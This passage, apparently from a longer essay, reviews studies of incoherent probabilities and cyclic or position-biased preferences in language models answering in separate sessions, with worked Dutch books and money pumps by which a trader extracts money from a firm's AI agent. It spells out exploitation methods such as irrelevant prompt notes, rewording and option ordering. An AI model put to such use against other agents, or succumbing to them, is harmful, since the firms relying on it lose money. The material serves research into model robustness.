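| Buys 0 to 1 at 0.3833 | −0.3833 | +0.6167 | −0.3833 |
| Sells −1 to 1 at 0.8167 | −0.1833 | −0.1833 | +0.8167 |
| Total | +0.0334 | +0.0334 | +0.0334 |

The trader makes 3.34 cents on a total stake of 3 dollars, or 0.0111 per unit staked. The distance is also 0.0111, because raising each of the two smaller probabilities and lowering the large one by that amount makes the smaller two sum to the large one.

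### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

That example is one of the more incoherent results in Andrews and Sarkar's study. They chose 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date. For each of these 100 stock-days, they showed a model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, without naming the company, and asked about the next day's return. They divided returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. This gives 14 events, each made up of one, two or three of the ranges.

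Andrews and Sarkar asked each question in an independent session with no access to the other questions or their answers. They chose this format to mimic deployments in which different users ask questions in sessions that share no context. They collected 365,100 answers across all their experiments.

They ran most of the experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The average arbitrage profit against it was 0.0021 per unit staked, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0015 to 0.0027. The profit was at least 0.1% of the stake on 48 of the 100 stock-days, at least 0.5% on 15, and at least 1% on 6. Rounding accounts for a profit of at most 0.00005, because the model gave its answers to four decimal places.

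This was the lowest average among the fifteen models. The highest was 0.1994, for Mistral Small 3.2, so making its forecasts coherent would require changing at least one answer by about 20 percentage points on average. The frontier models in the test, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all fell between these two averages, so none was more coherent than the model with the lowest average, an open-weight model about a year old.

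The models differed much less in accuracy than in arbitrage profits. Andrews and Sarkar measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred and 0 if not), so lower is better. Scores ranged from 0.1966 to 0.2157, while arbitrage profits varied by a factor of about 100. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But coherence does not guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster could be perfectly coherent while being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

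GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities became less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar asked it about related events. They gave it the histories of two stocks and added questions about where both returns would fall, such as stock A below −1 and stock B above 1. This raised the average arbitrage profit by 0.0024, which is more than the single-stock average itself. Questions that linked several days also raised the profit.

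Some increase of this kind is automatic, because the arbitrage profit can never fall when the trader has more events to bet on. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of eight questions. In half the sets, the questions about both stocks covered every part of one of the single-stock events, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. The other half spread the same number of questions across different events. The profit was 0.0010 higher for the sets that covered every part of an event, and the difference was 0.0021 in a similar comparison across two days. A trader who can choose the questions should therefore ask about an event and all its parts.

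### Changes to the question

Andrews and Sarkar also varied how they asked GPT-OSS-120B about the original 14 events.

| Change to the query | Effect on arbitrage profit |
|---|---|
| Add a count of past returns in each range | Falls |
| Tell the model to count them itself and start from the result | Rises a lot |
| Name the company | Rises a little |
| Name the company and add a news headline | Rises a lot |
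| Add an irrelevant personal note | Usually rises, by up to about ten times |
| Average five answers to each question | Falls modestly |
| Ask about an event and its complement together | Falls |
| Ask about two loosely related events together | Rises |
| Ask about all 14 events together | Falls almost to zero |

The first two rows may reflect the separation between sessions. Sessions all start from the same figures when the query supplies the counts, but each may make its own mistakes or adjustments if it has to do the counting.

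In one irrelevant note, the person asking mentioned having drunk coffee that morning, and in another, that their phone battery was at 70%. The largest increases came from an optimistic note about the stock and from one by a self-described novice whose gut feeling was a probability of around 70%. Some of these notes might carry a little information about the stock, but answers that take them into account should still be coherent. A likely explanation is that a mention of 70% pulls many answers towards 70%, including those about an event and its complement, which then sum to more than 1.

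A trader who writes the offers could add notes like these. Under the test suggested earlier, which reduces each offer to an accurate statement of its terms, any profit that depends on such a note would count as manipulation. But the answers to the baseline queries, which had no such notes, were still incoherent.

Averaging repeated answers helped little because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same probability in all five runs in 95% of cases. The incoherence therefore comes mainly from differences in how the model answers different questions, and very little from chance. A trader can learn a price in one session and expect the next session to offer it too.

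### Separation as a cause

When GPT-OSS-120B received all 14 questions in one query, the remaining arbitrage profit was about what rounding would produce. The model, the price history and the events were the same as before. For this model and these events, answering in separate sessions caused nearly all of the incoherence.

Separate sessions can still produce coherent answers. A policy that computed every answer from one fixed distribution, such as the proportion of the last 60 returns in each range, would answer all 14 questions coherently without sharing information between sessions. Separation does harm when the policy's underlying forecast changes with the question. Coherence improved when a session included an event alongside others that restrict its probability, but pairing loosely related events made the answers less coherent.

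This protection differs from the one Rabinowicz describes, in which the agent keeps its incoherent credences but refuses the whole package of bets. In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, seeing the questions together changed the agent's probabilities. The agent could then decide on each bet separately, and a trader would find almost nothing to exploit.

Andrews and Sarkar ran this experiment on only one model, which was already the most coherent of the fifteen, and only for one stock and one day, so the result doesn't show that Mistral Small 3.2 would improve as much. A firm also can't count on receiving all the related questions at once, because the trader decides when to ask them. In principle, a record of earlier prices would be enough to avoid a Dutch book. If the earlier prices are coherent, some probability distribution fits them all, and the session can safely state the probability that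 this distribution gives the next event. However, a model might not find such a price.

### Forecasts about the news

People ask models about elections, wars and product launches as well as stock returns. Zhu and Griffiths, in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, had already found that models often break the rules of probability in systematic ways that resemble human errors. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models on questions taken from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold or generated from news articles. They built groups of logically related questions, asked each one separately, and checked the answers against ten rules.

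OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, often failed. The table gives its failure rates on six of the ten rules.

| Rule | What coherent answers satisfy | Forecasting sites | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 18% |
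| And | P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 24% | 23% |
| And/or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 57% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

Paleka and colleagues also measure inconsistency by a trader's guaranteed profit, but their trader faces a market maker whose price moves with each trade. They count a failure when this profit reaches 0.01. Stating 0.50 for an event and 0.60 for its opposite reaches that threshold, and a smaller inconsistency is enough when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. On Andrews and Sarkar's scale, the arbitrage profit for 0.50 and 0.60 is 0.05, about 24 times the average for GPT-OSS-120B. So o1-mini's failures were large, though the questions were also messier and the model is now old.

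Violations of the paraphrase rule are especially easy for a trader to exploit, because the trader only has to buy a bet from a session that saw one wording and sell it to a session that saw another. In an independent preprint, Dragonevskiy found a similar weakness in small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters). Their answers were close to coherent when every question had the same format, but when the format changed or the questions included negations, a trader could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked.

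Dragonevskiy suggests that ordinary training may produce these differences. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from writers who assert a claim and half from writers who deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. A model that predicts text well will use a question's style to predict the answer. It might give the claim a probability of 0.60 in one style and 0.40 in the other. This is sensible for predicting the text, but a trader can choose the style freely, so the style is no evidence of whether the claim is true.

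A low arbitrage profit also doesn't guarantee good forecasts. In Dragonevskiy's training experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model reached near-zero incoherence while giving almost maximal confidence on most questions. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster could pass their negation and paraphrase rules by answering 50% to everything. In their data, more consistent models generally forecast better, but the relationship varied by rule. The correlation between arbitrage violations and the Brier score was 0.92 for the conditional rule on the forecasting-site questions and −0.36 for negation on the news questions.

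They also tried to repair a model's forecasts by asking it related questions and replacing its answer with the nearest consistent one. This made the model more consistent on the rules they targeted, but didn't reliably help on other rules or improve accuracy. Separate sessions can undo part of the repair. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.50 for one wording of a question, 0.60 for a second and 0.70 for a third. In a session that receives the first wording, the model compares it with the second and answers about 0.55. In a session that receives the second, the model compares it with the third and answers about 0.65. The two corrected answers still differ by about 0.10.

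### When a later session learns something

So far, every session has had the same information. David Lewis found a Dutch book that works when new evidence arrives between bets, and Paul Teller published it in 1973, crediting Lewis. The Dutch book concerns conditional credence, an agent's credence in one thing supposing that another is true. In betting terms, this is the agent's price for a bet that is refunded if the supposition is false. Under the rule of conditionalization, after an agent learns some evidence and nothing else, its credence should equal its earlier credence conditional on that evidence.

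Suppose a morning session gives a probability of 0.20 that the weather service will issue a storm warning by evening, and a probability of 0.75 that it will rain tomorrow if there is a warning. An evening session that has the warning in its context gives rain only 0.50. The trader offers three bets, with stakes that Rabinowicz takes from an example by David Christensen:

1. In the morning, the agent pays 1 dollar for a bet that pays 5 dollars if there is a warning.
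2. Also in the morning, the agent pays 15 dollars for a bet that pays 20 dollars if it rains, with a refund if there is no warning.
3. In the evening, if there is a warning, the trader pays the agent 10 dollars for a bet that pays 20 dollars if it rains.

Each price matches the credence of the session that accepts it.

| Agent's result | No warning | Warning, then rain | Warning, no rain |
|---|---|---|---|
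| Bet 1 | −1 | +4 | +4 |
| Bet 2 | 0 | +5 | −15 |
| Bet 3 | Not offered | −10 | +10 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If there is a warning, the agent loses 5 dollars on the second and third bets, because it buys for 15 dollars what it later sells for 10. The first bet spreads this loss over both cases, so the agent loses 1 dollar whether or not there is a warning. In general, the guaranteed loss is the probability of the evidence, times the gap between the two credences, times the stake on the main bet. Here that is 0.20 × 0.25 × 20 = 1 dollar.

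The trader can profit whether the later credence is too low or too high. In an example from Talbott's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (2008), the agent sells a bet for 50 cents and later buys one like it for 60 cents. The agent also buys a two-cent side bet that pays ten cents if this loss occurs, so it loses two cents in every case.

A person might avoid this trap by remembering the price they gave in the morning, but an evening session has no record of that price, and its own prices may be coherent. The trader needs to know in advance how an evening session will respond to a warning, but can find out by showing a fresh session a mock warning. Work by Qiu and colleagues, cited by Andrews, gives reason to expect such gaps. It found that language models fail to apply Bayes' rule (the formula for updating a probability on new evidence) correctly, though training improved them greatly.

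Foresight doesn't necessarily help. The philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out that the trader can make the third offer even if the agent refuses the first two, like the persistent broker in the earlier money pump. Suppose the trader adds a reward of 10 cents for accepting each bet. Refusing the morning bets won't prevent the evening offer or change the evening session's answer, so by the morning session's credences, accepting each morning bet is worth 10 cents more than refusing it. The agent accepts every bet and loses 80 cents if there is no warning, or 70 cents if there is.

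The trader's profit is guaranteed only if the evening session receives exactly the evidence the trader expected. If it receives new satellite images as well as the warning, it might reasonably price rain at 0.50, or at 0.90. At 0.90, the trader could no longer buy the bet back for less than 15 dollars. A change in price between two sessions is therefore evidence of a Dutch book only if the trader knows what else the later session will receive.

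Philosophers disagree about whether Dutch books over time reveal irrationality. The same method works against an agent who refuses to defer to their own future judgment because they expect it to be poor, and that refusal seems reasonable. In *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, Mahtani concludes that Rachael Briggs's test for separating the convincing arguments of this kind from the misleading ones is wrong. Gallow argues that the Dutch book arguments for conditionalization are invalid. A firm can lose the dollar whichever philosopher is right. If the morning session is right to distrust the evening one, the firm should fix the evening session, for example by removing misleading material from its context.

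### From stated probabilities to lost money

Andrews and Sarkar's models stated probabilities but didn't accept any bets, and there is some evidence that this difference matters. *llms choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports 25,920 calls to four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models tended to choose the safer of two gambles in one session and to put a higher price on the riskier one in another, so the price a model states is an unreliable guide to what it will choose.

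How much this protects a firm depends on how the firm uses the model. If a program places orders based on the stated probabilities, it makes no difference whether the model would have accepted the bets. If the model itself decides whether to accept each offer, the arbitrage profit shows only that its stated probabilities are inconsistent. To find out whether the firm can then lose money, someone would have to offer the bets from the linear program to the model in fresh sessions and see which ones it accepts.

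Andrews and Sarkar also acknowledge that nobody could trade on their models' forecasts and describe the profits as a measure of incoherence rather than financial returns. On a total stake of 1 million dollars, GPT-OSS-120B's average profit would be worth about 2,100 dollars to a trader, and Mistral Small 3.2's about 199,000 dollars. A trading fee of a quarter of a cent per dollar staked would more than wipe out the first and barely affect the second. A firm could get the same protection by requiring a margin on every bet, as long as the margin is at least as large as the arbitrage profit. It could also refuse any price worse than the one on a public exchange, which would limit a private trader but wouldn't help with events that no exchange covers.

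However, the arbitrage profit depends only on the stated probabilities, so a trader can calculate it before offering anything and bet only when it is large enough to cover the costs. With GPT-OSS-120B, that might mean waiting for the 6 stock-days in 100 when the profit was at least 1%.

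## Whether language models' preferences form cycles

The hosting firm lost money because its instructions ranked the contracts in a cycle. Better instructions would remove that cycle, but instructions never cover every choice, and the model has to make the remaining ones itself. If the model's own preferences are cyclic, a broker can run the same three swaps even when the firm has made no mistake. Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that this is inevitable for any agent that works by predicting text. Experiments have found few cycles, but they have found another inconsistency that a trader could exploit just as well.

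### Why prediction might produce cycles

A language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next. Under greedy selection it outputs the most probable word, and under sampling it picks one at random according to the probabilities. Goldstein makes two assumptions about these probabilities. The first, semantic coherence, is that the probability of an answer depends on what the question means. For example, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether a claim is true should give "no" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether it is false. The second, uncertainty, is that the model spreads its probability over several answers.

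Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.4 when asked whether Smith will win an election, and also 0.4 when asked about Jones. Only one of them can win, so semantic coherence requires 0.8 for "Smith or Jones will win". Under greedy selection, the model picks the more probable answer to each question, so it answers no to Smith, no to Jones, and yes to "Smith or Jones", which can't all be true.

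The contradiction alone doesn't lose the agent money. Suppose the agent stakes 50 cents on each of its three answers, and each bet pays 1 dollar if the answer is right. Exactly two answers are right whoever wins, so the agent pays 1.50 dollars, collects 2 dollars and makes a certain profit. It would lose money if it treated its best guesses as nearly certain and staked 90 cents on each, because it would pay 2.70 dollars to collect 2 dollars. Some philosophers also think it is reasonable to assert whatever is most likely, even if the assertions conflict, so Goldstein puts more weight on choices.

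For choices, the uncertainty is over complete rankings. The table gives Goldstein's probabilities, and the letters can stand for the three hosting contracts.

| Ranking, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

The rankings that place A above B have a total probability of 0.6, as do those that place B above C and those that place C above A. Under greedy selection, the model therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is the cycle that the broker exploited. Each ranking in the table is consistent, but greedy selection in effect takes a majority vote among the rankings for each pair, and majority votes can form a cycle even when every voter's ranking is consistent.

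Goldstein traces the problem to choosing the most likely answer rather than the most valuable option. An agent unsure of its ranking could instead average over the possible rankings. If it gave each contract two points for first place and one for second, all three would average 1 point, and it would have no reason to pay for any swap.

Sampling makes the agent easier to exploit, because each session may in effect follow a different ranking. With the probabilities in the table, the agent has a 60% chance of accepting each of the broker's swaps. The broker can repeat a refused offer in a new session, so a full cycle takes five offers on average.

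When a model's answers are sampled, two contracts are enough for a money pump. Suppose sessions holding B pay a small fee to swap it for A 90% of the time, and sessions holding A pay a similar fee to swap it for B 10% of the time. A trader then needs about 11 offers on average to move the firm from A to B and back, collecting two fees. At 99% and 1%, the trader would need about 101 offers. Near-certain answers slow the pump but don't stop it, unless the trader gives up or each offer costs the trader something.

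### Uncertainty without a cycle

Goldstein's claim that the architecture guarantees cyclic preferences is too strong under greedy selection. If one ranking has a probability above one half, greedy selection follows it on every pair, so there is no cycle. Even when no ranking is that probable, a cycle need not appear.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, supply the material for a counterexample. They show that when a model answers with a single word, its choice rule has the same form as a standard economic model of choice, in which each option has a fixed score plus a random disturbance. At the usual sampling setting, the probability of choosing A over B is

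P(A over B) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B)),

where V(A) and V(B) are the scores the model computes for the two answers. Suppose that a model gives each contract the same score in every session, and that it chooses A over B with probability 0.60 and B over C with probability 0.60. The formula then gives a probability of 0.69 for A over C. These probabilities match a distribution over rankings in which the likeliest ranking has a probability of only 0.28, so both of Goldstein's assumptions hold. But greedy selection always picks the higher score, and scores can't go round in a circle.

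So greedy selection produces cycles only if the scores shift in certain ways from one question to another. Goldstein partly allows for this, noting that the extent of the problem depends on whether a model's uncertainty is confined to rankings that largely agree. The argument about sampling still holds, because the model in the counterexample chooses B over A 40% of the time.

Real models often break the assumption of semantic coherence. Goldstein's example is the "reversal curse": a model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may be unable to say who the first woman in space was. Larger models have this problem less often. Failures of coherence would protect an agent only if they followed a very particular pattern. For example, a model might treat its choices between A and B and between B and C as primary, then give almost all its probability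 to the choice between A and C that agrees with them. Goldstein thinks this would make the model worse at predicting text, because human writers' choices between A and C vary as much as their other choices. An accidental failure, such as an answer that changes with the wording, is more likely to help the trader than the agent.

Goldstein expects a language model's probabilities to be spread out because such probabilities predict varied human text well, and because training methods often penalise extreme predictions. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn reward, weakens this case for uncertainty, since a reward for making the better choice pushes the model towards giving that choice all the probability. Goldstein sets reinforcement learning aside because a model trained this way still produces its answers from probabilities over words, which is true but doesn't show that those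 probabilities are spread out.

Training can also target consistency directly. Buchanan and Foster used supervised learning to train Llama 3.1 8B (a small open-weight model from Meta) to choose according to their own value formula, with penalties for cycles and for favouring one position in the list of options. They trained two versions with different attitudes to risk. On new test questions, the nearly risk-neutral version had no cycles, while the more cautious one had cycles in 5 of 120 sets of three options. A firm can evidently train a model to come close to a chosen set of preferences, but this method did not reliably remove every cycle.

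### The model as agent, the context as agent

In Goldstein's examples, the model answers each question in a separate context. The argument is much weaker if the questions come one after another in a single conversation, because the context then includes the earlier answers. A capable model that has already chosen A over B and B over C in that conversation might be almost certain to choose A over C.

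Goldstein therefore distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context. The agent of the model would have one set of beliefs and preferences across all conversations, and the argument casts doubt on this agent. The agent of the context forms during one conversation, as each answer adds to its commitments, and ceases to exist when the conversation ends. It may be fully consistent. Goldstein compares it to a resolute chooser, and the transcript serves as the record of its plan.

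An agent of the context lasts for one session, but a trader can deal with many sessions and influence which preferences form in each. With the rankings in the table above, a session that chooses first between A and B, and then between B and C, would settle on the ranking A, B, C. A session that chooses first between B and C, and then between C and A, would settle on B, C, A. Each ranking is consistent, but the two disagree about whether A is better than B, so the trader can sell contract A to the first session and contract B to the second.

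Some researchers have looked for coherent beliefs inside models, in their internal activity or in the probabilities of their words, instead of in what they say. Goldstein doubts that these internal states guide action in the way beliefs do. The firm has a simpler reason not to rely on them, which is that the trader deals only with the outputs. (Goldstein sees a possible benefit in this, since people might use money pumps to take resources away from a rogue system.)

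### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster tested seven open-weight and five commercial models in June 2026. Each prompt described two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation (how much the return varies), and the model chose one by answering with a single letter. Every query ran in an isolated session, and in the main experiment none of the models reasoned before answering. The instructions didn't say how much risk to accept, so each model had to supply its own preference.

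There were six tests:

- Completeness: does the model answer with one of the letters on offer?
- Monotonicity: does it prefer a portfolio with a higher return and less risk?
- Continuity: as one portfolio gradually improves, does the preference switch at some point?
- Transitivity: do choices among three portfolios, made two at a time, fit a single ranking?
- Reflexivity: when both options are the same portfolio, does the model choose each letter equally often?
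- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: do the odds between two portfolios stay the same when the list gains a third that is worse than both?

All twelve models scored a perfect 1 on monotonicity and continuity, and most scored close to 1 on completeness. The table gives their scores on the other three tests.

| Model | Transitivity | Identical options | Irrelevant third option |
|---|---|---|---|
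| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
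| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 |

Four of the twelve models had no cycles, and eleven scored above 0.95. The exception, Claude 4.5 Haiku, had a cycle in about one in seven of the scored sets. Buchanan and Foster estimated its preferences from repeated answers to each question, so some of the cycles among closely matched portfolios may be due to chance.

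The scores in the other two columns are much worse. A score near zero for identical options means that the model almost always chose the same letter. A score of 0.5 for the irrelevant third option corresponds to a threefold change, in either direction, in the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other when a third is added. Gemma 4's score corresponds to about a fifteenfold change.

These transitivity scores are strong evidence that separate sessions don't routinely produce cycles. They don't fully test Goldstein's argument, though, partly because portfolios involve only one trade-off. Buchanan and Foster describe each model's preferences by a formula: expected return minus risk aversion times a measure of risk. Suppose that a model is uncertain only about its level of risk aversion. For any two portfolios, there is at most one level at which the better choice changes, so the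 majority answer always matches the choice at the median level. Since a single level of risk aversion ranks all portfolios consistently, greedy selection would produce no cycles here, however uncertain the model was. A cycle could arise more easily among contracts that differ in speed, reliability and support.

The scores are also a poor guide to how consistently a model picks the option it prefers, because the test considers only which option is more likely to be chosen. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.994 on transitivity, but by Buchanan and Foster's estimates its preferences are weak. If it valued one portfolio five percentage points of return above another, it would choose that portfolio only about 55% of the time. A trader could move the model to the worse portfolio and back in about four offers on average. Gemma 4, which had a lower transitivity score, would choose the better portfolio more than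 99.9% of the time in the same choice.

A trader can also search for the rare cycles by questioning fresh sessions. The experiment used 170 portfolios, which form 804,440 sets of three. If only 1% of these sets produced a cycle, the trader would have about 8,000 to choose from. Most would probably involve close comparisons, on which the agent would pay only small fees.

Small changes in wording also affected the results. When Buchanan and Foster replaced the conversational prompt with a compact list of the same figures, Ministral's transitivity score fell from 0.994 to 0.893, and its estimated risk aversion fell by more than half. For some pairs of portfolios, the two levels of risk aversion lead to opposite choices, so a trader could sell the cautious portfolio under one wording and the risky one under the other. The test suggested earlier for separating exploitation from manipulation, reducing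 an offer to an accurate statement of its terms, doesn't settle this case because both wordings are accurate and neither contains a sales pitch.

### Gambles and the expected-utility axioms

In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) tested language models with gambles that psychologists had designed to look for cycles in people. One set runs from a 7/24 chance of 5 dollars to an 11/24 chance of 4 dollars in four small steps. Someone choosing between these gambles can easily make the same kind of mistake that Mr. S. made with his professorships, by taking the bigger prize when the chances are close but the better chance when the chances differ enough to notice.

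The experiment covered ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3. Song and colleagues presented every pair in both orders, wrote the chances and prizes in six formats, and repeated each question with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 choices. No choice could influence another. They then compared the results with two definitions of transitivity for agents that choose at random:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: if an agent chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it chooses A over C at least half the time.
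- The mixture model: the agent draws a consistent ranking at random for each choice. With up to five options, this requires P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) to be at most 1 for every three options.

Goldstein's example satisfies the mixture model, since 0.6 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8, but fails weak stochastic transitivity. An agent can therefore draw a consistent ranking every time and still have majority choices that form a cycle.

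Song and colleagues calculated 600 Bayes factors, which measure how strongly the data favour one statistical model over another, and found 11 violations. All 11 involved chat or instruct versions, which developers have trained further to hold conversations and follow instructions. This fits poorly with Goldstein's argument, which should apply most directly to base models, since they only predict text. However, 11 violations are too few to show that the extra training causes cycles.

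Both this experiment and Buchanan and Foster's transitivity test combined the results from the two orders of each pair. This is sensible for finding an underlying ranking, but it hides a preference for one position. A model that always chose the first option would have a combined probability of one half on every pair, which would satisfy both definitions above even though its choices did not depend on the gambles.

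The expected-utility axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern require more than transitivity. An agent must be able to compare any two options, its preferences can't jump when probabilities change slightly, and it must satisfy independence (which is different from independence of irrelevant alternatives). Independence means that if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 25% chance of X to a 25% chance of Y, provided that it gets the same thing the other 75% of the time.

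Suppose an agent prefers a certain 30 dollars to an 80% chance of 45 dollars, but prefers a 20% chance of 45 dollars to a 25% chance of 30 dollars. Many people have these preferences, which violate independence. The firm starts with a ticket that has a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where it pays 30 dollars. One session pays a dollar to exchange this for a ticket with the same chance of reaching a second stage, where it has an 80% chance of paying 45 dollars. If the ticket reaches that stage, a later session, which is shown only a choice between 30 dollars and the gamble, pays another dollar to take the 30 dollars. The firm is then 2 dollars worse off than if it had kept its original ticket. If the ticket doesn't reach the second stage, the firm is 1 dollar worse off.

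The evidence on these axioms is mixed. In a review of this work, Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations in language models, but substantially fewer when the models used more reasoning. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models largely satisfied the axioms, but sometimes had unappealing goals. A capable model that works out each option's value before choosing may well be more consistent, although two sessions can still arrive at different values. Larger models are also not always more consistent, since the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 did much worse than the 8-billion-parameter version in Buchanan and Foster's test with identical options.

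### Putting a price on inconsistent choices

Counting cycles doesn't show how much they cost. Echenique, Lee and Shum proposed a money pump index in 2011 for people's purchases at different prices. The index is the money that a trader could extract from purchases that contradict each other, as a share of spending.

Suppose a firm's agent buys computing and storage on two days, spending 10 dollars each day.

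| | Price of computing | Price of storage | Agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 | 1 | 4 computing, 2 storage |
| Tuesday | 1 | 2 | 2 computing, 4 storage |

On each day, the agent could have bought the other day's bundle for only 8 dollars. Its Monday purchase therefore suggests that it prefers Monday's bundle, while its Tuesday purchase suggests that it prefers Tuesday's. If both days' prices recur, a trader could buy each bundle on the day it costs 8 dollars and sell it to the agent for 10 dollars on the other day.

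For two purchases, write p₁ and p₂ for the prices and x₁ and x₂ for the bundles. The index is

[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₁)] / (p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂),

where p₁·x₁ is the cost of the first bundle at the first prices. Here it is (2 + 2) / 20, or 0.2, so the trader could extract 20 cents for every dollar of the agent's spending. Longer cycles work in the same way, with each bundle compared to the next one in the cycle.

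The index is above zero whenever the purchases contradict each other in this sense, but Andrews points out that it can change abruptly. If Tuesday's bundle had cost exactly 10 dollars on Monday, the index would be 2/20, or 0.1. At 10.01 dollars, the agent could not have afforded it on Monday, so the purchases would not contradict each other and the index would be zero.

In 2023, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with a related measure, based on how far the budgets would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear. Perfectly consistent choices score 1, and the purchases in the example above would score 0.8. GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 in each of four areas, including choices about risk and food, and outperformed human subjects. But each question involved only two goods and there were fairly few budgets, so the model had few chances to contradict itself. Andrews reports that Wen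 (2025) found that consistency fell substantially when the prompt gave the model a specialist role, such as biotechnology expert. Sessions with the same standing instructions avoid some of this variation, unless the trader's text can assign a role.

Neither measure shows that a trader would succeed in practice. Chadwick and colleagues (2025) came closer by constructing money pumps and Dutch books against language models from the models' inconsistent preferences and probabilities.

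### A preference for the first option

Buchanan and Foster say a model's choice between two identical portfolios has no economic consequence, since the investor ends up with the same thing. But a model's preference for the first or second position also affects its choices between different portfolios. They presented pairs to the seven open-weight models in both orders and counted how often a model chose the same position both times. This never happened when one portfolio was better in every respect. It happened for 14% of the pairs that involved a trade-off between risk and return, and for 42% of the pairs in which the two portfolios were equally valuable by the model's own estimated preferences.

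In a hypothetical example, contracts A and B are worth the same to the firm, but a session values an option 3 dollars more when it is listed first. The firm has A, and the broker sends each offer as a list of two options.

| Session | Listed first | Listed second | Choice | Total fees paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switch to B for 2 dollars | Stay with A | Switch | 2 |
| 2 | Switch to A for 2 dollars | Stay with B | Switch | 4 |
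| 3 | Switch to B for 2 dollars | Stay with A | Switch | 6 |
| 4 | Switch to A for 2 dollars | Stay with B | Switch | 8 |

After four sessions, the firm has contract A again and has paid 8 dollars. The broker has described every offer accurately, and each session would make the same choice if asked again. This pump works with only two contracts and no randomness. The strict-improvement rule doesn't stop it, because each session judges the switch to be an improvement, and the rule was proved only for sessions that all rank the options the same way.

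The contracts don't have to be equally valuable. Let b be the value that a session adds to the first option, and let d be the amount by which it otherwise prefers A to B. A session holding A will pay up to b − d to switch to B, and a session holding B will pay up to b + d to switch back. These add up to 2b, so d makes no difference to the broker's profit on a round trip. If A is worth 5 dollars more than B and b is 3 dollars, the broker can pay the firm just over 2 dollars to take B, and then charge just under 8 dollars for the return to A. The trader can use the price to turn an easy choice into a close one, where position matters most. (This assumes that b is the same for every pair and price, which is only roughly true of real models.)

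Buchanan and Foster's estimates give a rough idea of b. Dividing each model's position bias by the weight it gives to expected return expresses the bias in percentage points of return. The result is about 0.4 for Gemma 4 (which favours the second option), 2.2 for Qwen 3 14B and 4.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. The bias varies with the portfolios on offer. Qwen 3 8B favoured the first option in the main set of portfolios and the second in a random sample, so a trader would need to test the model on similar offers first.

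When Buchanan and Foster asked four of the smaller models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the estimated position bias grew in all four, though in one it switched from favoring the first option to favoring the second. By the same rough calculation, b rose from 4.5 to about 14 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B. Larger reasoning models may behave differently.

The trader could also exploit an irrelevant third option. If sessions choose A over B from a list of two, but B over A when the list also includes a contract worse than both, the trader can add the bad contract when selling B and leave it out when selling A. The experiment measured changes in the odds rather than how often the choice reversed, so this would work only on pairs close enough for the change in odds to reverse the choice. As with position, the trader can set the fee to make a pair close.

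## Sessions that are each consistent and still lose together

A firm could respond to these inconsistencies by training its model until every session has coherent credences and transitive preferences, whatever the order or wording of the offers. A trader could still take the firm's money, because sessions that are each consistent can make choices that together lose money.

### Risks that should be combined

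In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave people a pair of choices:

- a sure gain of 240 dollars, or a 25% chance of gaining 1,000 dollars
- a sure loss of 750 dollars, or a 75% chance of losing 1,000 dollars

With large hypothetical stakes, 73% of people took both the sure gain and the risky loss. When the results are added up, that pair is worse than the risky gain and the sure loss together.

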